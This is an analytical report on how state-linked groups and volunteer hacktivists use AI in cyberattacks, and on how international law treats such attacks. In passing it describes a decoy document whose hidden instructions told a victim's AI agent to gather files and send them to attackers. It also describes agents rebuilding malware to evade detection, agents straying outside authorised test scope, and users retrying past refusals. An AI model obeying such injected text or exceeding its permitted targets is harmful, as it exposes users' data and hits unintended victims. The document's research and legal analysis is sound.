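In October 2026 another Russian security firm, F6, counted at least nine groups that had used AI against Russian organisations that year. F6 does not class any of them as volunteers. *Хакеры посадили ИИ за терминал* (Antipov, 2026) reports that F6 considers all nine to be pro-state APT groups. Eight of them are Mythic Likho, HeartlessSoul, GOFFEE, PhantomCore, Rezet, Eagle Werewolf, SkyCloak and AITencShell APT. The ninth is a set of attacks that F6 could not tie to a known group. In November F6 published a study of Rezet's AI tools (CNews, *Шпионские связи*, 2026).

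Some of these groups also seem to want money. PhantomCore stole and destroyed data when it started in 2022, and later began to encrypt victims' systems for profit. Positive Technologies' *Mythic Likho resumes targeted attacks on Russian critical infrastructure* describes ransom as Mythic Likho's goal, whereas F6 thinks the group probably steals confidential information. The label "pro-state" is therefore F6's judgement, and other analysts read the groups' motives differently, but neither firm describes them as patriotic amateurs.

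The evidence of AI use also varies in strength from group to group. For Mythic Likho, F6 relied on the style of the comments in one program as evidence. On a server linked to PhantomCore, it found an open-source platform that uses AI to coordinate more than 100 security tools, but the platform was not running during the attack that F6 studied. In October an unidentified group sent out a document with hidden instructions for the victim's AI agent to collect files and send them to the attackers. F6 had not seen a fully autonomous attack. According to CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026), the firm describes these operations as run by people who use AI as a working tool.

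### Tools for attacking industrial equipment

The August 2026 warning from US agencies matters most for the kind of sabotage that CARR and Z-Pentest attempted. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that hackers were using AI to write programs that exploit known weaknesses in Siemens programmable logic controllers in the United States. These controllers are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and machinery. The programs look like ordinary monitoring tools and let the hackers read and change a controller's data and instructions. Their main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

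The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. This is the clearest official statement that AI has lowered the skill needed for industrial attacks, but they gave no measurements. They described the activity as probable reconnaissance and preparation, and reported no damage.

They also did not identify the hackers. Federal agencies had warned in July of Iran-affiliated hackers targeting controllers from several manufacturers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). In early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian actors. A link to Iran is therefore plausible, but this does not show whether the people behind the Siemens campaign were officers, contractors or volunteers.

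### Does AI make a novice a hacker?

Controlled studies can compare similar people with and without AI. Case reports cannot settle what AI tools have changed, because they include only hackers who got far enough for someone to notice them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned such a study from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI tools, and the models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two versions of Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three chains of tasks, each covering a complete attack, and the researchers compared novices with people who had a technical background.

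In the trial, AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. The results are consistent with AI helping beginners most, but they do not prove that it did.

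AI helped the novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" help, meaning that AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to keep going. A collective that recruits the public might value this more than help with advanced attacks. The IT Army's organisers had to write guides and supply programs for newcomers, and a chatbot can answer their questions at any hour. The trial did not test whether people who get through the first steps become useful members of a group.

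The models in the trial are now old. The UK AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete by themselves in 80% of attempts, where length is the time human experts would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, about twice as fast as it had estimated in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models then improved faster than projected. The trial is therefore good evidence of what novices could do with 2025 models, but it probably understates what they can do now.

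In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model with more experienced people. They matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other could use no AI. Everyone spent eight hours on an identical copy of a network in which only one part was reachable from outside. Experts then checked each reported weakness against the evidence and scored its severity.

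The people with AI found more real weaknesses on more machines, and more of them reached the internal parts of the network. Yet the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The same AI agent, run by itself with the same time budget, gained no foothold on any internal machine. With this model, at least, AI made people who already knew something about the work more effective but could not replace them.

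Stronger models can do more without human help. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion in the UK institute's tests. The model still struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make it generally available, so an ordinary volunteer could not have used it.

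The AI-assisted testers also attacked machines outside the permitted area far more often. Yu and colleagues found that which targets the AI treated as permitted could shift as it explored further and as the human tester intervened. Professional testers have a contract that marks the boundary. A volunteer who lets an agent explore a foreign network may hit a clinic or a supplier that nobody meant to attack, adding to the haphazard damage the NSA had already warned about.

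Cases from outside the laboratory point to the same middle group of people with some training. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese speakers that targeted roughly fifty organisations and found previously unknown flaws in security products. Two of the operators were computing undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a security company. GREYVIBE, a group that attacked Ukraine with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, worked faster than its skill would suggest, according to VPNCentral's *GREYVIBE Hackers Use ChatGPT and Google Gemini to Support Cyberattacks on Ukraine*. But the security firm WithSecure found design flaws in one of the group's tools, which an AI had probably helped to write, and these flaws let researchers watch some of the group's activity over time. A hacker who cannot judge the AI's code may not notice such mistakes.

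### More victims in less time

A single volunteer could already attack many websites before AI agents existed, as the lone defacer of 178 Russian sites did in 2022. But a simple program can sometimes deface poorly protected websites one after another. Stealing databases from organisations such as political parties usually takes separate decisions for each victim, because every network is different. AI agents can make many of those smaller decisions, which is why one hacktivist could get into 14 organisations.

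Criminals have used AI agents in the same way. Anthropic linked several cases to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. In one, attackers broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. *Russian-speaking hackers used AI assistant for cyberattacks on companies* reports, citing an investigation by the security firm Gambit Security, that a ransomware operator from the Aurora group used an AI coding assistant in attacks on ten organisations between 8 April and 21 May 2026.

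The criminal cases also give the best evidence on speed. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen developer credential to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Among participants in the RAND trial who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Those differences were not statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed, so they don't show how much time AI would save a typical beginner.

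Speed could matter more to a volunteer collective than to an intelligence service, because most volunteers would lose interest before finishing an attack that takes months to prepare. The first wave of volunteer attacks after the invasion of Ukraine faded within weeks. No study has yet measured whether AI has lengthened such waves or made them more harmful.

People still make the most important decisions. In the cases Anthropic describes, humans chose the targets, decided how to profit from the results and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The company also notes that greater autonomy does not necessarily mean greater harm, since people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found.

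### What Russian state hackers get from the same tools

Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers a Russian espionage group that used Claude. The company considers the evidence consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the United States and Britain attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. That is fewer than the French-speaking hacktivist's 42, but the number of targets is a poor measure of what each attacker achieved.

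The group wanted to stay hidden and collect intelligence. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers. To reach Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers who were travelling, they broke into at least three companies that manage hotel Wi-Fi.

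The professionals and the hacktivist had the same kind of AI, but the professionals also had a clear list of intelligence needs, experienced operators and the patience to exploit what they stole. The hacktivist published the stolen data, which seriously harmed the people named in it but also ended any secrecy.

Analysts disagree about which hackers gain more from AI. Anthropic argues that AI has given both kinds of hackers access to the same advanced capabilities, and that intent now distinguishes them better than sophistication does. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that low-risk and high-risk users differed in orchestration, roughly the ability to combine AI agents and tools into a working operation. Two-thirds of the accounts had used AI for attack tools such as malware, according to a summary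 by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). By contrast, Positive Technologies' *ИИ в 2026* concludes that professional APT groups currently benefit most.

Both positions can be true, because an amateur may improve more relative to a low starting point, while a professional gets more value from each hour saved. The available evidence favours Positive Technologies on who benefits more overall, since most known users with political aims are state-linked groups. Csernatoni and Pawlak likewise caution that the first large AI-run espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, does not show a "full democratization" of hacking, because a highly capable state-linked group was behind it. But they think barriers may fall for ideological groups over time.

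### Do volunteers need a state less?

Between them, CARR and NoName057(16) allegedly received money, software and targets from Russian state bodies. AI could replace some of the technical help, but it cannot pay volunteers, protect them from arrest or provide secret information about a target.

The French-speaking hacktivist is the best evidence that a person can manage without any of this. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which let software use a paid AI service and charge the account's owner. The stolen keys gave the hacktivist free computing power and hid the activity among the owners' legitimate traffic. But the campaign still depended on Anthropic's service, and Anthropic eventually disrupted the campaign.

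Skilled volunteers could work without state help before AI tools existed, as the Belarusian Cyber Partisans did. CISA and its partners did not mention AI among the reasons Z-Pentest broke with the GRU. Researchers have not yet shown that any collective gave up state help because AI had replaced it.

Volunteers can download some AI models and run them outside the developer's control. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, keep records and ban accounts. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer of such an "open-weight" model cannot see what a hacker asks the copy to do or switch it off, and the hacker can retrain it to refuse less.

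In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to try at least three more times. The refusals slowed people down but did not stop them all. Yu and colleagues chose their DeepSeek model partly because it could support authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. A government can also cut off access to a company's model. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, a US export-control directive in 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, which effectively disabled them for all customers. Such a directive could not disable a copy of a model on a volunteer's own machine.

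Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If capabilities double every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, the closed models can handle tasks two to three times as long. But by Epoch AI's estimate, the best open-weight models of October 2026 were roughly as capable as the closed models of spring 2026, and therefore probably better at hacking than anything the RAND participants used.

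A collective is fully independent of AI providers only if it runs the model itself, but large models need expensive hardware that many volunteers do not have. If the group uses a hosting company instead, that company can cut it off. Even state hackers have relied on a hosting company. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention that APT28, a Russian government-backed espionage group, used an open-source model against Ukrainian targets through the US company Hugging Face.

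### Reasons to doubt the effect on volunteers

Many of the reports come from companies with something to sell. BI.ZONE, F6 and Positive Technologies sell protection against the attacks they describe. The industrial security expert Brian Proctor, who told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time", runs a company that tests industrial systems for weaknesses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) refers to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, and Google also sells security services. Anthropic's interest is mixed, because each case shows that its model is powerful but also that its safeguards initially failed to prevent misuse. BI.ZONE's low estimate is more credible because an alarming figure would have served the firm better.

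Victims sometimes also dispute the reports. In February 2026 Bloomberg and other outlets reported Gambit Security's finding that an attacker had used Claude to steal some 195 million tax and residents' records from Mexican government bodies. Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco denied that they had been breached, and the government had published no official account by May, according to 佐々木 (2026), in *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

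AI also adds little to DDoS, the most common volunteer attack. NoName057(16)'s software already runs the attack for its recruits. The force of a DDoS attack depends mainly on how many machines take part and how well the target is protected, so an AI agent that explains networks to a recruit will not multiply the traffic.

Many break-ins were just as simple because the victims had weak passwords or none. The August 2026 advisory also lists default or minimal login protection on controllers as a way in. AI makes little difference to how easily hackers get into such systems. But CARR's members often did not understand the processes they disturbed, and tools that read a controller's program could help hackers like them choose more damaging changes once they are in. The agencies' warning shows that unidentified hackers are working on such tools, but not that volunteers have them.

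Defenders can use AI too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri tested 58 people on recognising fraudulent emails or signs of a network intrusion. With AI, they wrongly flagged fewer genuine emails and missed fewer intrusions. In Britain, government teams used AI models to search the public code of government software and recorded 407 security findings, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. Some of the weaknesses could have let attackers bypass login checks or run their own programs.

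These gains go first to organisations whose staff can act on what the AI finds. The Danish waterworks in Tureby used the password 1234, and changing it would have been a more useful first step than any AI tool.

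## Which volunteer attacks would break international law?

Even if a volunteer's attack legally counts as an act of the government the volunteer supports, that government has broken international law only if the attack breached an obligation it owed to the injured state. Hacking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but no general treaty forbids states to hack one another. Lawyers therefore apply older rules, which states developed with troops, ships and bombs in mind. From least to most serious, these are the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, the ban on intervening in their affairs and the ban on using force against them. In wartime, international humanitarian law also forbids attacks on civilian objects.

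No international court has applied these rules to a cyberattack, so the best evidence of what they require is governments' own statements. Many governments have published "national positions" on how international law applies online. According to a survey by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, 17 of NATO's 32 members had issued their own positions by early 2026, and a joint European Union declaration covered ten more.

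### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, which is why French police cannot make an arrest in Spain without Spain's consent. Governments agree that sovereignty extends to computers, but they disagree about whether a state can breach it by cyber means alone. Most NATO members treat it as a rule that a state can break. Britain, with some American support, treats it as a principle that underlies other rules. If Britain is right, a state that knocked a foreign ministry's website offline for a day would break no rule of sovereignty, even if it openly ordered the attack. The injured state would have to show intervention, force or the breach of some other obligation.

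The British view is losing support. Lahmann, in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, describes an emerging consensus that sovereignty is a rule. He sees separate challenges to it from the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and from China, Russia and Iran. But two Five Eyes members, Canada and New Zealand, accept a separate rule of territorial sovereignty. Thailand and South Korea also said in 2025 that sovereignty applies to what states do in cyberspace, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

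States that accept the rule still have to decide how serious an operation must be to break it. New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) sets the threshold at "significant harmful effects" on another state's territory. New Zealand considers the scale of the effects, the aim of the operation and the nature of the target, and does not regard every unauthorised intrusion as a breach. Canada's position, which the CCDCOE reproduces, excludes negligible effects but includes the loss of function of equipment that relies on the affected systems. It covers unintended consequences as well as intended ones. Most NATO members would probably see a breach where an operation caused substantial physical damage or injury, see none where the effects were trivial, and judge anything in between case by case.

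Most volunteer attacks are trivial by this measure or fall in the uncertain middle. Data theft is especially hard to classify because it may leave the victim's systems working normally. New Zealand says that espionage alone does not violate territorial sovereignty.

### Intervention

A state may not coerce another state in matters that each may decide freely, such as its political system, economy or foreign policy. In New Zealand's view, an operation breaks this rule when it both significantly affects one of these matters and is intended to deprive the target state of control over it. New Zealand's examples include falsifying a vote count and deliberately causing serious loss of function in a country's healthcare system, financial system or electricity network.

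Volunteer attacks often fall short of unlawful intervention, which requires coercing a state on a matter it may decide freely. NoName057(16) disrupted the websites of Danish parties and local authorities before the 2025 municipal elections. Elections are such a matter, but people still voted and officials counted the votes. Killnet attacked countries that were helping Ukraine. Foreign policy is also such a matter, but a government can keep sending weapons when its airport websites fail for a few hours.

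Purpose is also difficult to judge because volunteers and organisers can want different things. A recruit may run the group's software for a few dollars in cryptocurrency while an official picks targets to punish a government. New Zealand refers to the state's coercive intention, which it says can sometimes be inferred from the effects. On that view, the recruit's motive would matter less than the official's reason for choosing the targets.

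### Force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the ban applies whatever weapon a state uses, so a malware attack can count as a use of force. Most governments decide whether a cyber operation does by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional use of force. The Court used scale and effects in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident.

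The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a handbook by an international group of legal experts convened by the CCDCOE, lists factors for judging whether a cyberattack is comparable to a use of force. They include severity, immediacy, directness, military character and the state's involvement, and severity matters most. Nihreieva (2025), in *State responsibility for cyberattacks as a use of force*, stresses that under the manual, physical harm to people or property is enough by itself, while "mere inconvenience or irritation" never is.

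The attacks of 15 February 2022 fall between these extremes. A large DDoS attack blocked the websites of Ukraine's defence ministry, its army and its two largest banks, and disrupted the banks' mobile apps and cash machines. Nihreieva notes that it caused no physical harm, but argues that it was probably part of the preparation for the invasion. She also points out that a missile is still an armed attack if air defences shoot it down, and asks why a serious cyberattack should count for less because the defenders contained it. The comparison is weaker for volunteers, because it is clear what a missile would have done, whereas the result of a hack depends, as she says, on the target's defences and the attackers' ingenuity.

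Most governments consider an armed attack, which gives the victim a right of self-defence, graver than other uses of force. The United States does not make this distinction. As an example of an armed attack, New Zealand gives an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life. No known volunteer attack has been nearly this serious.

AI makes the difference between intervention and force more important. Intervention requires an intention to coerce. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in March 2026 that the legality of force depends on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, and that intentions will be harder to reconstruct as operations become more autonomous. If a volunteer's AI agent strays from a ministry's network into a clinic's, the unintended harm to patients could count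 as force or as a breach of sovereignty, but it would be poor evidence of intervention.

### What counts as an "attack" in war

Humanitarian law applies only to acts linked to an armed conflict. Under the test Rodenhäuser takes from war crimes cases, the conflict must have played a substantial part in the person's ability or decision to act, the manner of the act or its purpose. The law therefore covers someone who hacks a warring party out of outrage at the war, but not a ransomware gang that wants only money, even if its victim is in Kyiv.

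The law forbids attacks on civilian objects, which are broadly all those that make no effective contribution to military action. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A hacker who raises a boiler's pressure until it explodes has plainly committed an act of violence. If the hacker only switches the boiler off in January, lawyers disagree. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), published by a centre at the US military academy at West Point, the law professor Rain Liivoja sets out the main views, which run from narrow to broad:

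- An attack must cause injury, death or physical damage. Israel takes this view explicitly. Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark and New Zealand come close to it by requiring effects like those of a conventional attack.
- It is also an attack to disable a system so badly that its owner must replace physical parts. Most of the Tallinn experts thought so, because they regarded the need for new parts as a form of damage.
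- Disabling a system is enough, even if nothing breaks. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds this view, and France applies it even when the loss of service is temporary and reversible. Austria, Colombia, Germany, Ireland, Japan and Slovenia also accept some version of it.
- Destroying or corrupting data can be an attack even if the system still works. This depends on whether data is an "object" in the legal sense.

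Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, counted the governments on each side for the UN's disarmament research institute. Of the 24 states that had mentioned "attack" in a national position, six leaned towards requiring physical damage, 12 accepted something broader, and six had not decided. Only 11 had addressed whether data is an object: seven considered it one, two did not, and two wanted further study. Most of the world's governments have said nothing on either question.

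Supporters of the narrow view rely on the ordinary meaning of "violence" and on the fact that the rule had always concerned physical harm. Their opponents rely on the purpose of the law, since civilians without electricity for a month suffer in the same way whether a hacker burned out a transformer or locked its controls. The opponents' argument seems stronger for long outages of essential services, and weaker for a website that is back the next morning.

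Ukraine suffers many cyberattacks and has also recruited volunteers to carry out its own, so it has an unusual interest in the answer. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of its defence ministry, describes the ministry's internal Green Paper in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). Under the Green Paper, physical damage is enough, and so is a loss of function that requires new parts. Zavorotko calls this a middle position, but according to Liivoja, most of the Tallinn experts already held it.

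Zavorotko applies the test to the December 2023 hack of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The hack cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled bank terminals and relays for air-raid alerts. She finds it plausible to call this an attack, but she does not say which parts Kyivstar had to replace, and the Green Paper's test depends on that. Most of the IT Army's DDoS attacks on Russian companies would fall below the test's threshold.

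An operation below the threshold of an attack can still be unlawful. Rodenhäuser points to Article 48 of the Protocol, which requires warring parties to direct their "operations", not only their attacks, against military objectives. Parties must also take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. He finds it hard to reconcile this duty with deliberately hacking civilian targets.

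### A bank, a water main and a hospital

The attacks below illustrate how the thresholds differ, on the assumption that the volunteer's act counts as the state's in each case.

A DDoS attack takes a bank's website offline for a day. Customers cannot log in, but branches and cash machines work. Canada and New Zealand would probably find the effects too slight to breach sovereignty. The attack is also unlikely to count as intervention, because it affects one bank rather than the country's financial system. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, the disruption would count as inconvenience, which is never a use of force. In peacetime, the attack therefore probably does not breach international law, although the hacker can still go to prison. In war, Israel would not classify it as an attack, but France might, because the website no longer provides its service. Rodenhäuser concludes that DDoS operations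 are not automatically excluded from the notion of attack. Even if this one is not an attack, the state has still directed an operation against a civilian target.

In the second case, hackers change the pressure in a village's water system and a main bursts, as happened at Tureby in Denmark. Physical damage on another state's territory is the clearest sign of a breach of sovereignty, although New Zealand might question whether a few broken pipes are "significant". Nothing suggests the hackers wanted to force a decision on the Danish government, so intervention is hard to show.

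Whether the act was a use of force is less clear. The *Tallinn Manual* treats physical harm to property as sufficient, while New Zealand refers to "significant damage". Few governments are likely to accuse another state of using force over one village's water main. If the village were in a country at war with the hackers' state, however, the act would be an attack under every current view of humanitarian law, because burst pipes are a foreseeable result of excessive pressure. Humanitarian law also gives extra protection to objects that civilians need to survive, and forbids destroying them or making them useless. Denmark is not a party to the war in Ukraine, so the peacetime rules matter more in its case.

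In the third case, hackers encrypt a hospital's records, and doctors must postpone operations. Canada's test covers loss of function, so the injured state has a reasonable claim that the attack violated its sovereignty. It would have a stronger claim if the hospital turned ambulances away. The attack would count as intervention only if it had an aim behind it and caused disruption closer to that of a whole health system. If patients died, the state could argue that the attack was a use of force, but it would need to show that the missing records, not the patients' illnesses, caused the deaths.

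In war, the hospital case is the easiest of the three. Humanitarian law protects medical units from all harmful operations, including those that are not attacks, so it matters little here whether encrypting data counts as an attack. Costa Rica says that encrypting data with ransomware is an attack even though the victim can recover the data. Even the states that do not regard data as an object accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people. Liivoja cautions that not every medical facility qualifies for the special protection given to medical units, but one that does not is still a civilian object.

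Some volunteers have heard of the rule against attacking hospitals. Advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers in 2023, one of which forbids any cyber operation against medical facilities. Chatham House reports that Killnet and the IT Army both told the BBC they would follow the rules.

### Can small harms add up?

In July 2026 researchers described what they believed was the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, in which an AI agent broke into a server, moved through the network, encrypted the data and drafted the ransom demand. Suppose volunteers used AI agents to carry out ten thousand small attacks on small firms, all attributable to a state. If no single attack breached the state's obligations, would the state have broken international law?

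The idea of adding small attacks together comes from the law of self-defence. According to Opinio Juris' *Deterring the Next Invasion* (2023), Israel used it in the 1970s to justify bombing the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon, arguing that a series of small attacks could amount to an armed attack even if no single one did. Lawyers call this the "accumulation of events" theory, or *Nadelstichtaktik* (German for "needle-prick tactics").

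Several governments now apply the theory to cyberattacks. Defense One (2021) reports that France accepts it if the combined effects are grave enough, or if the cyberattacks accompany a physical armed attack. NATO's leaders said in 2021 that the cumulative impact of significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack.

Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* (2026) extends the argument to lesser wrongs. It relies on Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility, under which a state can breach an obligation through a series of acts or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". Every armed attack is also a use of force, every use of force is also an intervention, and every intervention also violates sovereignty. If small acts can add up to an armed attack, there is no principled reason why they could not add up to a violation of sovereignty,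 the least grave of these wrongs.

Canada says that a series of cyber activities can violate territorial sovereignty even if none of them would do so alone. Britain has said that a wider pattern of brief cyber activities might collectively be wrongful, although it does not recognise sovereignty as a separate rule.

The main legal objection is that Article 15 covers only acts "defined in aggregate" as wrongful. According to the International Law Commission's commentary and James Crawford, the special rapporteur who completed the Articles, this means wrongs that are systematic by definition, such as genocide and apartheid. A DDoS attack is not systematic by definition, and the rule of sovereignty does not refer to a series of acts.

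*Aggregating Illegality* replies that the text of Article 15 contains no such limit, that the commentary gives its examples only as illustrations, and that tribunals have gone further. For instance, they have found that a state can expropriate an investor through many small measures, none of which takes the property outright. These rulings are good evidence against the narrowest reading of Article 15, but none concerned cyberattacks. The one that concerned sovereignty dealt with whether a state had reasonably exercised its own sovereignty over archipelagic waters, not whether it had violated another state's.

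Accumulation may also make it too easy to go to war. The German scholar Christian Tams warned of an "open-ended license to use force". This danger is real when accumulation gives a state a right of self-defence. It is much smaller when a state adds attacks together only to show that another state violated its sovereignty, because that violation does not permit a military response.

A further objection is that the combined effect of many inconvenient attacks may still be only inconvenience. In the Lieber Institute's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (2024), Angela Morello observes that armed force would look disproportionate or unnecessary in response to temporary, non-destructive disruption. The *Tallinn Manual* leaves open whether a cyber operation that causes no deaths or destruction can be an armed attack, while Singapore holds that it can in limited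 circumstances.

How the harm is distributed probably matters more than the total. If ten thousand small websites each fail for an hour, on different days over a year, few people outside those businesses notice. If volunteers block every bank in a small country for the same week, wages and bills go unpaid. The state would then have a strong claim for a breach of sovereignty, and perhaps for intervention, even though each bank suffered no more than the bank in the earlier example.

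The injured state must also show that the acts are connected. In its 2025 position, Belgium looks for links in time, source and cause. The Tallinn experts required "convincing evidence" that the acts came from a single originator or from several acting in concert. A government that plans a campaign has good reason to hide these connections.

Groups such as NoName057(16) and the IT Army give their volunteers common target lists, which sometimes help show that attacks are connected. But a list doesn't prove that a particular attack followed from it. In the Cambridge study of the IT Army, few of the recorded attacks on listed targets came on the day the target was promoted.

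AI agents could remove some of these clues. Investigators often connect attacks by their shared tools and habits, and *Aggregating Illegality* warns that each agent may develop its own signature. An agent that chooses its own route into each network may leave ten thousand incidents that look unrelated. Records of the instructions given to the agents would then be better evidence of a campaign than traces on the victims' machines, but the hackers or the AI company usually hold those records.

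Some lawyers would count attacks by different attackers together when judging whether they amount to an armed attack. In the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), Brigadier-General Paul Ducheine of the NATO Defense College imagines a corrupted phone update, ransomware on the railways and sabotage of a power line hitting several NATO members in 2031. In his scenario, the alliance treats them as one armed attack. Ducheine would still require credible evidence of a relationship between the attackers, such as a common goal or some kind of unified command.

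A shared goal cannot be enough to hold a state responsible, since thousands of volunteers can want the same side to win without any contact with its government. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2005, when it considered Uganda's claim of self-defence against rebels who had attacked it from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Court held that the attacks were not attributable to the Congolese state, even if they were treated as cumulative.

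## When is a volunteer's attack legally the state's own act?

Whether a volunteer's attack fits one of the grounds in the Articles on State Responsibility depends on the facts of the volunteer's relationship with the state. Calling hackers volunteers does not free a government from responsibility for them, nor does a group's calling itself an army make it part of the state.

The closer a hacker is to the state, the less an injured country has to prove about each attack. If an on-duty GRU officer floods a bank's website with traffic, the country needs to show only that the hacker was an officer acting in an official capacity. If the hacker is a student, the country must also connect a Russian official to that attack.

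### Volunteers inside the state

Domestic law usually determines who belongs to the armed forces, so a volunteer who enlists in a military cyber unit becomes part of a state organ under Article 4. The European Court of Human Rights applied this reasoning to the armed separatists in eastern Ukraine and held, as Chatham House reports, that they were Russian state organs from the date they formally joined Russia's military hierarchy.

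Volunteers can also belong to the armed forces without enlisting. Rodenhäuser explains that humanitarian law treats an organised group as part of a state's armed forces if its command is responsible to the state for what its members do. The group needs a hierarchy that can impose discipline. A group that coordinates only through open channels, where anyone can take part, would probably not qualify, so subscribers to the IT Army's Telegram channel were probably not members of Ukraine's armed forces, despite the group's name.

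Once a hacker is part of a state organ, the state is responsible even when the hacker disobeys orders. In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who had tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, taken him to their barracks and shot him. The officers had exceeded their powers, but they had used their status and the means it gave them. Article 7 contains the same rule, so a state is responsible if a military hacker uses official equipment to disable a foreign power grid without permission, but not if the hacker robs a foreign bank purely for private gain.

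Ukraine could bring some of its volunteers into this category. In October 2025 its parliament approved, at first reading, a bill to create cyber forces within the armed forces. If such a law enrolled volunteers, Ukraine would be responsible for everything they did in their official capacity. Russian forces could lawfully attack the enrolled volunteers as combatants, but Russia could not lawfully prosecute those it captured for hacking that complied with humanitarian law. The law would not change the legal position of a Telegram subscriber who never joined.

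A group with no status in domestic law can also be a state organ in fact, but only if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy. An emergency team would qualify if a government assembled it from officials and security companies and kept it entirely under its own authority. The International Court of Justice has applied this test so strictly that neither the Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States financed in the 1980s nor the Bosnian Serb army met it.

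In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's report, Chinese and European lawyers list three conditions for attribution under Article 5: domestic law must confer public authority, the conduct must be an exercise of that authority, and the person must act in an official capacity. A security firm that defends government networks under a public mandate could meet them. Fedorov's message did not, because inviting people to attack Russian websites gives them no public authority. Even a law that allowed all citizens to hack an enemy would not be enough, since a state can permit conduct without delegating a public function.

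### Instructions, direction and control

Most volunteers fall outside both categories, so the case against a state usually depends on proving instructions, direction or control under Article 8. Lawyers often merge these terms. James Crawford treated direction and control as a single standard. Antonio Cassese, a judge in the Yugoslavia tribunal's leading case on the subject, grouped instructions with direction because both involve telling someone to do something.

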